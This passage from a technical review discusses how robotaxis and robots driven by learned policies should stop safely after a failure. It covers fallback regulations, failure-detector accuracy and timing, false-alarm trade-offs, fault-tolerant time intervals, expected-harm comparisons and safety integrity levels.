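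| In the lane | Usually unsafe, so there is a strong reason to move it | Less critical, because the speed difference is smaller | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane |
| On the shoulder | Usually the least risky place to stop on the road, but sometimes still too risky | Often acceptable while someone decides what to do | A usable shoulder, working steering and a view of the traffic it must cross |
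| At an exit or parking area | Away from fast traffic | Away from moving traffic | Several minutes of competent driving |

Only cars with mild failures can therefore reach the safest stopping places. A car that has lost its forward sensors may have no better option than to stop in its own lane. Stopping there is much harder to justify when a car has lost only its connection to the cloud, because it can still detect its surroundings and steer.

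Moving a car that has already stopped brings risks of its own. In Kröger and Brettin's examples, a remote operator's connection drops halfway through the manoeuvre, or a faulty car swerves into the next lane and stops there. Other drivers who have got used to treating the car as an obstacle may also be confused when it moves. The operator may therefore have to choose between two unacceptable risks.

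The paper's most demanding suggestion is to keep automated cars off any road where a stop would be unacceptable, even if they can drive it well. Applied strictly, this would close many elevated roads and tunnels to robotaxis. The paper also suggests letting the car travel somewhat farther before it stops, which seems more practical for mild failures. These suggestions are based on reasoning rather than measurements. The paper lists nearly 30 reasons for a stop but works through only five, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. It also deals with private cars rather than fleets.

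A driverless car that pulls over can still be in the way. Tandon and colleagues describe robotaxis in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away by hand. Nothing hit the car, so a count of collisions would not include the incident. A place where stopping is usually harmless can be a bad place to stop when an ambulance needs to get through.

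### What the rules require

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, requires little of a stopped car. Koopman notes that its minimal risk condition is only a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the standard excludes safety from its scope. On a literal reading, the cars in Wuhan's fast lanes met this definition, and the Cruise car arguably did too at its final stop.

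The United Nations rules on automated driving are newer but had not come into force by early December 2026. Delegates adopted the text of UN Regulation 185 in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

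The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance. According to that proposal, the rules determine when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The proposal's examples of where it might stop are the lane, the shoulder, beyond a motorway exit and the nearest parking spot, although these differ greatly in risk. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body behind J3016, is stricter. It would have the guidance state that a car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, though this does not require the car to reach one.

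A second proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), shows a gap in the reporting rules. A manufacturer must report that a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but need not report, under that heading, that a car reached one in an unsafe location. The regulation also does not define an unsafe location. Cars that stop in live lanes could therefore count as successful fallbacks. This gap matters more than it would under a conventional vehicle regulation because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

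The rules on when a car may leave a stop have a different gap. Kröger and Brettin report that the EU regulation lets a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An ISO standard from 2024 is stricter and always requires a human to be involved. Neither rule would clearly have held the Cruise car in place, because the car was pulling over to reach the minimal risk condition, not to leave it. In a case like Wuhan, a strict rule could prolong the danger. If the cars stopped because they had lost contact with the people who must release them, they could not move until the connection returned or someone arrived.

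China's draft rules address that problem more directly. *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes a February 2026 draft that covers cars whose human driver has ignored a request to take over. Such a car must carry out a "minimal risk strategy", which can include moving to a place where it does not hinder traffic before stopping. According to 数智研究社, a later draft, completed on 16 June, required the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

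China issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. 唐 and 周 (2026) report in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* that it is mandatory, covers cars that drive themselves with or without a human driver on standby (Levels 3 and 4), and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text but does not quote the clause. If the June wording survived, the car itself would need a reasonable strategy for handling a lost connection, though a manufacturer could argue that stopping in the lane is one.

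### When the whole fleet halts

Recovery teams usually plan for cars that break down one at a time. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each of which gets stuck once every 1,000 hours, independently of the others, and takes half an hour to clear. On average, 0.5 cars are stuck at any moment, so two or three crews can cope. But if all the cars depend on the same network, they are exposed to common-cause failures, and one network fault can strand 100 of them across the city in a minute.

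Robotaxis had stopped together on a smaller scale before Wuhan. Tandon and colleagues cite a California court case about roughly ten that stopped in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, clustered in narrow streets and unable to clear the road. In the December 2025 power cut, the cause was outside the fleet, but it became a fleet-wide problem because the cars shared a queue for human help.

Stopped cars can also block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing about the San Francisco power cut for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Some cars may have to be moved before others can leave, which is difficult to arrange if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend several minutes on a car that can't move because another is still blocking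 it.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which require the operator to dispatch staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The rules also require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. These requirements are useful for single breakdowns. But if 100 cars stop at once and ten crews need 20 minutes for each, including travel, the last car waits more than three hours. With one remote officer for every three cars, two thirds of the stranded cars would also have to wait before a remote officer could first check them.

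Cars that can clear the road by themselves scale much better, because nobody has to be sent to move them. However, Kröger and Brettin warn that there may not be enough space for many vehicles to stop on the shoulder. At 7 m each, 100 cars need 700 m of kerb, which is easy to find across a city but not on a single elevated road with no shoulder. There the cars would have to reach an exit, which takes at most three minutes of driving without contact if exits are 2 km apart and a car slows to 40 km/h.

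Whether those three minutes are acceptable depends on why contact was lost. If a data centre has failed, the car can still drive as well as before, and continuing to the exit is almost certainly safer than stopping in a fast lane. If an attacker has broken into the fleet's systems, the driving software may itself be compromised, and stopping immediately might be safer. The two cases can look identical from inside the car, so the designer has to choose a default in advance by comparing the expected harm (see *How a safe-state design is assessed*). Ordinary network failures are likely to be far more common than successful attacks, so the better default is probably to drive on slowly to the exit, with a firm time limit and a separate check that the brakes and steering still respond.

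## Can the monitor tell in time?

A simple timer can detect that a car has lost its network connection. Detecting that a learned policy is about to fail is much harder, because the policy keeps producing plausible commands. Halting, backup control and recovery can begin only after this detection, which must come while they can still work.

### What different monitors measure

An analytic test uses a formula to check for a known cause of trouble. Near a singularity, for example, the joint speeds an arm needs are at most the hand speed divided by the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. If the joints can turn at 2 rad/s and the policy may move the hand at up to 0.1 m/s, the monitor only has to check that the smallest singular value stays above 0.05. For a position estimate, the monitor can check the covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the estimate is in each direction. These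 tests don't need examples of failure, but they would not detect a policy that is reaching for the wrong cup.

Other monitors measure how far the current camera image, or the network's internal representation of it, is from the training data or from successful runs. They can raise false alarms because a policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three such detectors on simulated robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of these runs, and all three detectors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

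Their own detector, STAC, looks for disagreement between successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same period, so they should roughly agree. Two plans can differ harmlessly, by passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so STAC samples many plans each time and compares the two distributions. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. (STEP's stall test looks for the opposite sign, plans that barely change.)

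STAC detects a policy whose plans are inconsistent over time, but it can miss one that steadily puts an object in the wrong place, because that policy's plans are consistent. In tests where most failures were of this second kind, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that receives the video so far, the task description and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors detected 93% of failures, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

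A fifth kind of monitor is a classifier that reads the policy's internal features. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on features from the last layer of a VLA, using runs labelled only as successes or failures. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step. Failures from different tasks tend to produce similar features, so the classifier can work on tasks it was not trained on. In simulation, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success about 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. Backtrack's prediction head is another monitor of this kind.

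### How many failures they detect, and when

Two detectors from October 2026 also use signals from inside the policy but train only on successful runs. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear formula that estimates from a VLA's activations how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the average successful run. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how the policy divides its visual attention among the objects named in the instruction, the other objects and the gripper. It compares the sequence of these measurements with one from a successful run, stretching time where necessary so that a slow run does not count as a wrong one.

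| Detector | Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 20 real runs, pushing a chair | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s on average |
| Video model | Same runs | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s on average |
| STAC and video model | Same runs | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s on average |
| SAFE, version with memory | 600 simulated runs | 72% | 5% | 37% detected by halfway |
| Progress probe | Same runs | 64% | 5% | 19% detected by halfway |
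| OGAM | Four VLAs in simulation | 87–100% | 3–5% | Median of 5–12 s in a 20 s run |

The chair test had only ten failures, so each one counts for ten percentage points. OGAM's results look best, but the failures in its test all came from reworded instructions for ten kitchen tasks with the objects in fixed positions. It also cannot stop a run in the first five seconds, because it ignores the first two and then waits for three seconds of sustained deviation.

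Bhardwaj and colleagues report that SAFE detected 11% of the failures in the first quarter of a run, and the progress probe detected none. Some of these failures had not yet begun, so a low early detection rate is not always a fault in the monitor. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between the time of each alarm and when the failure started. It reports that a simpler version of SAFE, on new tasks with one VLA, raised its alarms late by an average of 27% of the run's length. This version adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score can only rise, and any long run eventually looks suspicious.

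In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training only on the part of each failed run before the failure began. They counted a detection only if it came by the time the failure began, and scored each detector over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20 out of 100. On unfamiliar skills in simulation, their detector scored 39.0 and SAFE scored 30.1. On a real robot doing new tasks, the scores were 25.8 and 25.1, so neither gave much useful early warning.

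The way tests end can also inflate a detector's score. A successful run stops when the task is done, but a failed one continues until time runs out. A clock that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps can therefore separate the two without any sensor. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a published detector, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that trigger no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, scoring 97.1% against FIPER's 71.2% on a block-pushing task.

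Such a clock is useless as a warning because it goes off after most successful runs have finished. A better test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data, where guessing gives 50%. Scores that give less credit for late alarms are also harder to inflate, and on one such score the clock never significantly beat FIPER. *ReAP* (2026) uses a similar score as its main measure.

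### How early the alarm must come

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. Every 0.2 seconds of detection delay adds 3 m, so a delay of 1.25 seconds doubles the stopping distance. To avoid a collision, the brakes must engage at least 1.25 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. If they engage only 0.41 seconds before, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

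For a robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s, the same 0.41 seconds is ample. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in a tenth of a second and travels 2.5 cm. The acceptable delay therefore depends on the machine. In 2024, the video model in the chair experiment took 14 seconds on average to answer, long enough for the car to travel 210 m. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they use the video model only for non-urgent failures, such as stalls. Newer video models are faster, but the one Bhardwaj and colleagues tested still took 0.55 seconds, about 20,000 times as long as their probe.

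### Task success assurance

The warning time of 0.41 seconds comes from Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*. They argue that a policy trained on demonstrations should run only with "task success assurance", meaning that the robot will carry out the task the way it learned it. Their monitor scores whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the training data and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A network combines these scores into a margin *h*, which is positive while the task can still succeed. A second network learns to predict the lowest margin in the rest of the run:

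*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = min over *k* ≥ 0 of *h*(*s*ₜ₊ₖ, *a*ₜ₊ₖ),

leaving out a discount factor. If the margins in a short run are 0.6, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, the training labels are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. The first state gets a negative label even though nothing is wrong yet, which is what makes early warning possible. Adding up the margins would give a reassuring total of 1.4. When *Q* is negative, the system nudges the policy's action in the direction that raises *Q*, in up to ten small steps.

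Learning *Q* requires failed runs, so Ahmed and Begum built a visual simulation from photographs of the real scene and collected about 500 runs per task, of which about 40% failed. On a real arm, success on two tasks rose from 20–25% to 100%, with 50 runs in each condition. (The 25% must be approximate, since 25% of 50 is not a whole number.) The monitor missed 0.84% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 1.58% of safe ones. At 20 checks a second, that could mean a false alarm about every three seconds, which would be intolerable if each one stopped the robot. A small nudge disrupts the robot much less, and the real robot needed fewer than one recovery per run.

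The assurance applies only while objects stay within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their usual positions and the lighting keeps them visible. Ahmed and Begum describe the assurance as empirical, not formal. Beyond these limits the predictions become unreliable, so the method helps least in the unfamiliar situations that make a monitor necessary. The simulation also predicted success in 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

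### Choosing the threshold

Most of these detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee on the false-alarm rate. A simple version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest score that each run reached.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
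4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *α*, and set the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top five, so the probability is at most 5%. This bound holds regardless of how the detector works or how its scores are distributed. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run.

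Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 successful calibration runs. In the chair experiment, Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% with ten. Even if the threshold is set at the highest of ten scores, the next successful run has a one in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding it and triggering a false alarm.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibrations, so a particular threshold can do worse. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the process on 14 divisions of their data. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of them, even on familiar tasks. It also guarantees nothing about missed detections, because it is set without data from failures. Their method uses both successes and failures to set a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection, with 90% confidence. It gives no threshold if the detector can't meet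 both, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, depending on the target. When it gave one, both limits held on familiar tasks every time.

All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new runs and calibration runs could have come in any order. A new task, different lighting or an update to the policy can break it. Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If the new conditions raise every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. *RESCUE* reports a similar increase for a SAFE-style monitor, which was tuned to 5% but raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on other tasks. New conditions can also lower scores, so that the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more failures.

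On new tasks, the false-alarm limit from Podolinsky and colleagues' method held in 40–86% of the certified cases, while the standard threshold met its target in at most 21%. The method is better, but its limit is no longer guaranteed in the conditions most likely to make the policy fail, and recalibrating it requires new successful runs in those conditions.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 1,000 runs it raises 0.95 true alarms on average and 9.99 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false. If *π* is the share of bad runs, *β* the detection rate and *α* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

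*πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

If one run in ten were bad, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Laboratory tests usually include many failures, so an alarm in a laboratory test is much more likely to be correct than one raised on a reliable policy.

A robot that halts on every alarm would stop about 11 times in 1,000 runs, ten of them needlessly, and someone would have to attend to it each time. Pausing for five seconds at each alarm instead would take less than a minute in total and leave time for a second check. If that check had the same error rates but made its errors independently, only about 10% of the alarms that passed both would be false. However, the two checks together would miss almost 10% of bad runs instead of 5%. Running the same monitor again on the same image would provide almost no benefit.

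Switching to a backup needs no human attention, but the machine may perform worse or abandon its task. At these rates there are more than ten needless switches for every useful one, so for the monitor to prevent more harm than it causes, a needless switch must do less than a tenth of the harm that a useful one prevents. A backup that only slows a rover down easily meets this condition, but if a humanoid's backup is a controlled fall, the same monitor could do more damage than it prevents.

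RESCUE estimates the time saved and lost by halting in a simulation where the policy failed in 13.7% of runs. The monitor raised an alarm when the hand had gone too long without moving more than 1 cm. In 1,000 runs, it would detect about 121 of the 137 failures. Stopping each one early saves about 0.09 of the time a reset takes, or 11 resets in all. Each false alarm loses the time of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to restart a task it would have completed. Halting would therefore break even at about nine false alarms among the 863 successes, a rate of 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

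That calculation counts only time, since every failure in the experiment was a run that went over its time limit. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every true alarm came early enough to prevent it, the tolerable false-alarm rate would rise to about 11% and the monitor would be worth using. A high false-alarm rate is therefore a much stronger argument against halting when the policy merely wastes time than when it can hurt someone.

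### Failing together

The calculations so far treat the monitor's errors as independent of the policy's. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and its monitor misses 5% of those failures, an undetected failure occurs once in 20,000 runs. Now suppose that a fifth of the failures have a cause that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, such as glare on a camera that both use. The monitor then misses all of that fifth and 5% of the rest, or 24% of all failures, and an undetected failure occurs about once in 4,200 runs.

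A classifier on the policy's own features inherently has this weakness. If the policy's network does not encode a hand entering the scene, its features may contain nothing for the classifier to detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect a similar problem in a test where a real arm poured coffee beans. A few spilled beans barely changed the image, and the probe scored 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It scored 0.84 when trained without that task, but the test had only 20 runs, so neither figure is very reliable.

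Disagreement between separately trained copies of the policy can also fail as a warning. Ahmed and Begum tested it with five copies and found that it separated safe states from unsafe ones barely better than chance, because the copies tended to output the same wrong action.

Combining monitors that use different evidence works better than using one alone. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two lightweight detectors that catch different kinds of failure, and found that only the combination was reliable across tasks. But combining monitors also produces more false alarms. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 5% of runs may together wrongly flag up to 10%. For failures that could injure someone, a separate sensor is the stronger safeguard, such as a force sensor in the robot's wrist that still works when the camera is covered. The wheel-slip check on the Cruise car was this kind of safeguard.

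### Exact tests and learned ones

The limits of learned monitors are a reason to prefer analytic tests wherever they exist, as they do for NaNs and singular postures. Supporters of learned monitors can fairly reply that no analytic test exists for most of what goes wrong in a kitchen. Suppose analytic tests detect every failure of certain kinds, which make up 20% of a policy's failures, and a learned monitor detects 70% of failures of each kind. Together they would detect 76% of all failures.

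Adding the exact tests increases the total only slightly, but it removes the uncertainty about the failures they cover. The tests also raise few false alarms, so a designer can let them trigger a full stop. An alarm from a learned monitor is better suited to triggering a response that does little harm if the alarm is wrong, followed by a stronger one if the risk grows.

Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, added a graded response of this kind to an unchanged policy. A learned critic lets low-risk actions through, slightly corrects those with moderate risk, and switches to a recovery controller when a collision seems likely. In simulation, this reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70% to zero for an arm reaching past an obstacle, but only from 65% to 41% for a robot in a large maze. The robot in the maze would therefore still need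 an exact check on its distance from the walls.

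## How a safe-state design is assessed

A monitor that catches 95% of failures can make a fenced robot arm safer and a walking robot more dangerous, because the result also depends on what the machine does after the alarm. Safety assessors therefore look at the whole sequence, from the first sign of trouble to the arrival of someone who can help. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the machine's operating states and the hazards in each.
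2. Name the safe state that the designers propose for each hazard.
3. Show that the machine can reach that state before the hazard hurts anyone.
4. Show that the machine stays safe there until help arrives.
5. Show that the whole mechanism works often enough.

A good result at the last step can't make up for a bad one at an earlier step. For example, a robotaxi that always stops, but does so in a fast lane, fails the fourth step even though it passes the fifth.

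### Different safe states for different tasks

Assessors list operating states separately because the same stop can be harmless in one and harmful in another. For the kitchen robot with the mug, the start of the list might look like this:

| Operating state | Hazard if the policy fails | Proposed safe state | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | The arm hits someone | Brakes hold the joints | The arm has pinned someone against the counter |
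| Carrying a full mug | Hot coffee spills on someone | The arm slows gently, keeps the mug level and holds it under power | A power cut opens the gripper |
| Handing over the mug | The robot lets go too soon | The arm stays still and keeps its grip | The person pulls hard and spills the coffee |
| Wiping beside a lit hob | The cloth catches fire | The arm withdraws, then stops | The camera has failed, so the arm withdraws blindly |

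Cutting the power would be acceptable only in the first row, and even there somebody would need a way to release the brakes.

Stolte and colleagues point out that keeping a system in a safe state may require neighbouring systems to react suitably. For example, if a robot arm can't withdraw from a hob, stopping is safe only if something turns the hob off.

Nobody can list a learned policy's wrong outputs in advance, so an assessor can assume that the policy may send any command the motors will accept, and work out what harm could follow in each operating state. The results are pessimistic, but engineers can improve them with measures that don't depend on the policy, such as a lower speed limit or a gripper too weak to crush a finger.

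### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets a deadline for reaching the safe state. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach the safe state must be less than this interval.

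Suppose a robot's hand is 30 cm from a person and moves at 0.5 m/s, so the system has 0.6 seconds to stop it. The monitor checks the policy every 0.1 seconds and needs two alarms in a row, which takes up to 0.2 seconds. Sending the stop command takes another 0.05 seconds and braking takes 0.1 seconds, for a total of 0.35 seconds. The design meets the deadline with 0.25 seconds to spare. If the monitor were a video model that took 0.55 seconds to raise an alarm, the total would be 0.7 seconds and the design would fail. Halving the arm's speed would double the available time to 1.2 seconds, and the video model would then be fast enough.

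The calculation must use the longest possible detection time, including any wait for the next check. Texas Instruments applies this rule to the self-tests in one of its chips. Its manual notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a similar interval called the process safety time.

Finding the fault tolerant time interval takes a good deal of judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) argues that ISO 26262 directs engineers to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* adds that engineers can usually record when a fault begins, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

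With a learned policy, the start of the interval is also uncertain. A policy that reaches for the wrong cup may have misread the scene several seconds before the hand moved, even though no component has broken. One workable convention is to start the clock at the first command that would lead to harm if nothing intervened. Because the interval is a minimum, the assessor must also use the worst case. If a person may stand 5 cm from the hand, the arm in the example has only 0.1 seconds to stop, and braking alone takes that long. A better monitor could not help, so the designer would have to slow the arm or keep people farther away.

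A backup controller has to meet the same deadline. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), every step of the switch to the fallback must finish within the interval. The logic that chooses between the two channels must also meet ASIL D, the strictest of the four automotive safety integrity levels. On a robot, that logic is the monitor and its switch, so the monitor must be well verified even if the backup is too.

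Centralising a car's computers can shorten the delay. However, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, it also creates a single point of failure, and designers may need redundant hardware and software to compensate.

The deadline covers only the time until the machine reaches its safe state, so the risk during the wait for help has to be calculated separately. If a car stopped in a lane has a 3% chance per hour of causing an injury, the risk is about 1% for a 20-minute wait and 0.1% for a two-minute wait. Sending help faster therefore makes the stop safer without any change to the car.

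### Comparing designs by expected harm

Assessors can compare a halt, a backup and no protection at all by estimating how many people each would injure. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a machine enters a degenerate region 100 times. Its monitor catches 95 of these events, misses five and also raises 900 false alarms. An event that nobody handles has a 20% chance of injuring someone. The expected number of injuries is

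*mq* + (*c* + *f*)*h*,

where *m* is the number of missed events, *q* is the chance that an unhandled event injures someone, *c* is the number of events caught, *f* is the number of false alarms, and *h* is the chance that the response itself injures someone each time it activates, including during the wait for help.

| Response | Injuries per activation | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
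| Halt that is nearly harmless | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| Backup controller | 0.2% | 2.99 |
| Halt in a dangerous place | 1% | 10.95 |

In all three protected designs, the five missed events cause one expected injury, and any other injuries come from the 995 activations. Halting becomes worse than doing nothing when those activations cause more than 19 injuries, or about 1.9% per stop. This threshold is far below the 20% risk per event because the machine stops about ten times for every event it catches.

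The 900 false alarms account for nine of the 10.95 expected injuries from the dangerous halt. If the designers make the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches only 85 events but raises only 90 false alarms, expected injuries fall to 4.75 with the dangerous halt but rise from 1.1 to about 3 with the nearly harmless one. The right alarm threshold therefore depends on the response, and a team that tunes the monitor before choosing the response may have to tune it again.

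The formula also shows why it can be sensible to attempt recovery first. Suppose a retry injures someone in 0.05% of activations and resolves 60% of the events that the monitor catches. Used alone, the retry leaves 38 caught events unhandled, and the total is 9.1 injuries. If the machine uses the dangerous halt for those 38 events, the total falls to 1.88, because no false alarm leads to a halt. This assumes that the machine recognises every failed retry and that every false alarm clears. If a third of the false alarms persisted and ended in a halt, the total would rise to 4.88, still less than half the total for halting every time.

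The same method helps with a robotaxi that has lost contact with its operator and can't tell a network failure from an attack. Suppose one loss of contact in 1,000 is an attack, and stopping in the lane injures someone 1% of the time in either case. Driving on to the next exit injures someone 0.1% of the time after an ordinary failure and 40% of the time during an attack. Over 1,000 losses of contact, stopping would cause ten injuries and driving on about 1.4. Driving on is the better default unless more than about 2.3% of the losses, or one in 44, are attacks. However, an attack might affect a whole fleet at once, and a city may reasonably consider 40 injuries in one night worse than 40 spread over several years.

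These sums also count a bruised hand and a death as one injury each. An assessor can correct this by weighting each outcome by its severity, but the weights are value judgements, and the risk may fall on people who gain nothing from the machine. The hardest number to find is usually *h*, because companies routinely count their machines' stops but may never learn that somebody swerved around a stopped car and hit a cyclist.

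### Integrity levels and performance levels

IEC 61508 sets reliability targets for safety functions. A safety function includes everything needed to achieve a particular protection. For "stop the arm when someone opens the gate", that means the gate switch, the logic, the wiring and the brakes. A risk assessment determines how reliable the function has to be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

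| Level | Chance of failure each time, if needed once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Only dangerous failures count towards these limits. In a fenced cell, a relay that sticks open is a safe failure because it only stops the motor needlessly, while one that sticks closed is dangerous because it leaves the motor running when someone opens the gate. On a walking robot, a relay that sticks open may be a dangerous failure.

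ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related controls of machinery, uses performance levels from *a* to *e*. Level *d* allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2. Engineers determine the level from the circuit's structure, including whether one failure can disable it, and from the average time before each channel fails dangerously. They also consider what share of dangerous failures the self-tests detect and how well the design guards against several channels failing from the same cause.

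IEC 61508 requires a low probability of failure, a minimum level of redundancy, and a development process that controls design errors. A function is rated no higher than its weakest result on the three. The development process matters most for neural networks. Relays wear out at different times, so a failure rate describes them well. But a network that misreads a certain scene will do so every time, in every machine that runs it. Its failure rate depends on how often that scene occurs, and may change as soon as the machine moves to a different building.

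### PRISM's claim to meet level 2

Sun and colleagues claim that PRISM, their monitor for whether a humanoid can stop safely, can meet the SIL 2 requirements for risk reduction. With its threshold at 0.47, the monitor flagged 99.38% of the states from which the robot could not stop safely, and they argue that reliability above 99% is enough. The arithmetic has some basis, since a miss rate of 0.62% lies between 0.1% and 1%, the SIL 2 range for safety functions needed once a year or less.

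But that range applies to the whole safety function. If the monitor alone fails 0.62% of the time, only 0.38 percentage points remain for failures of the cameras, the computer, the stopping controller and the motors. A stop can also fail after a correct warning. In the simulated task, stops ordered at random moments failed far more often than even SIL 1 allows. The designers would have to add something that keeps the robot in states from which it can stop safely, then measure how often the combined system fails.

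The once-a-year range is also wrong for this robot, because a working humanoid would pick up and put down objects many times a day, and those are the riskiest moments for a stop. The hourly limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot needed the monitor once an hour, a 0.62% miss rate would mean a miss about every 160 hours. That would be 6,200 times the limit if every miss were dangerous, and still 62 times the limit if only one in 100 were.

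The 99.38% is a classifier's accuracy in simulation. On the real robot's recordings, also with simulated stops, the accuracy was 94.1%. The resulting miss rate of 5.9% is nearly six times the SIL 2 maximum, although it would fall within the range for SIL 1. The paper does not state that the real-robot result used the same threshold, so the two figures are not a reliable comparison of simulation with hardware. A stricter threshold might catch more unstoppable states, but it would also cause more false alarms.

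Counting states can also hide a late warning. Suppose a robot's hand is in a cart for 50 recorded states, in all of which the robot can no longer stop safely, and the monitor detects the danger from the fourth state onwards. If this happened on every approach to the cart, the monitor would be 94% accurate but would never warn in time. An assessor would therefore score whole approaches and count a success only if the warning came while the robot could still stop safely.

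The paper doesn't describe how the monitor's developers controlled design errors, and no accuracy figure could show this. The monitor's poor accuracy on high-friction floors is an example of such an error, because every robot that used the monitor would have the same weakness. PRISM could still provide evidence for an assessment, especially by showing designers where a stop is likely to fail, but the results do not support a SIL 2 claim.

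### How many trials are enough

If a stop works in all of *n* independent trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The reason is that a stop with failure rate *p* passes every trial with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

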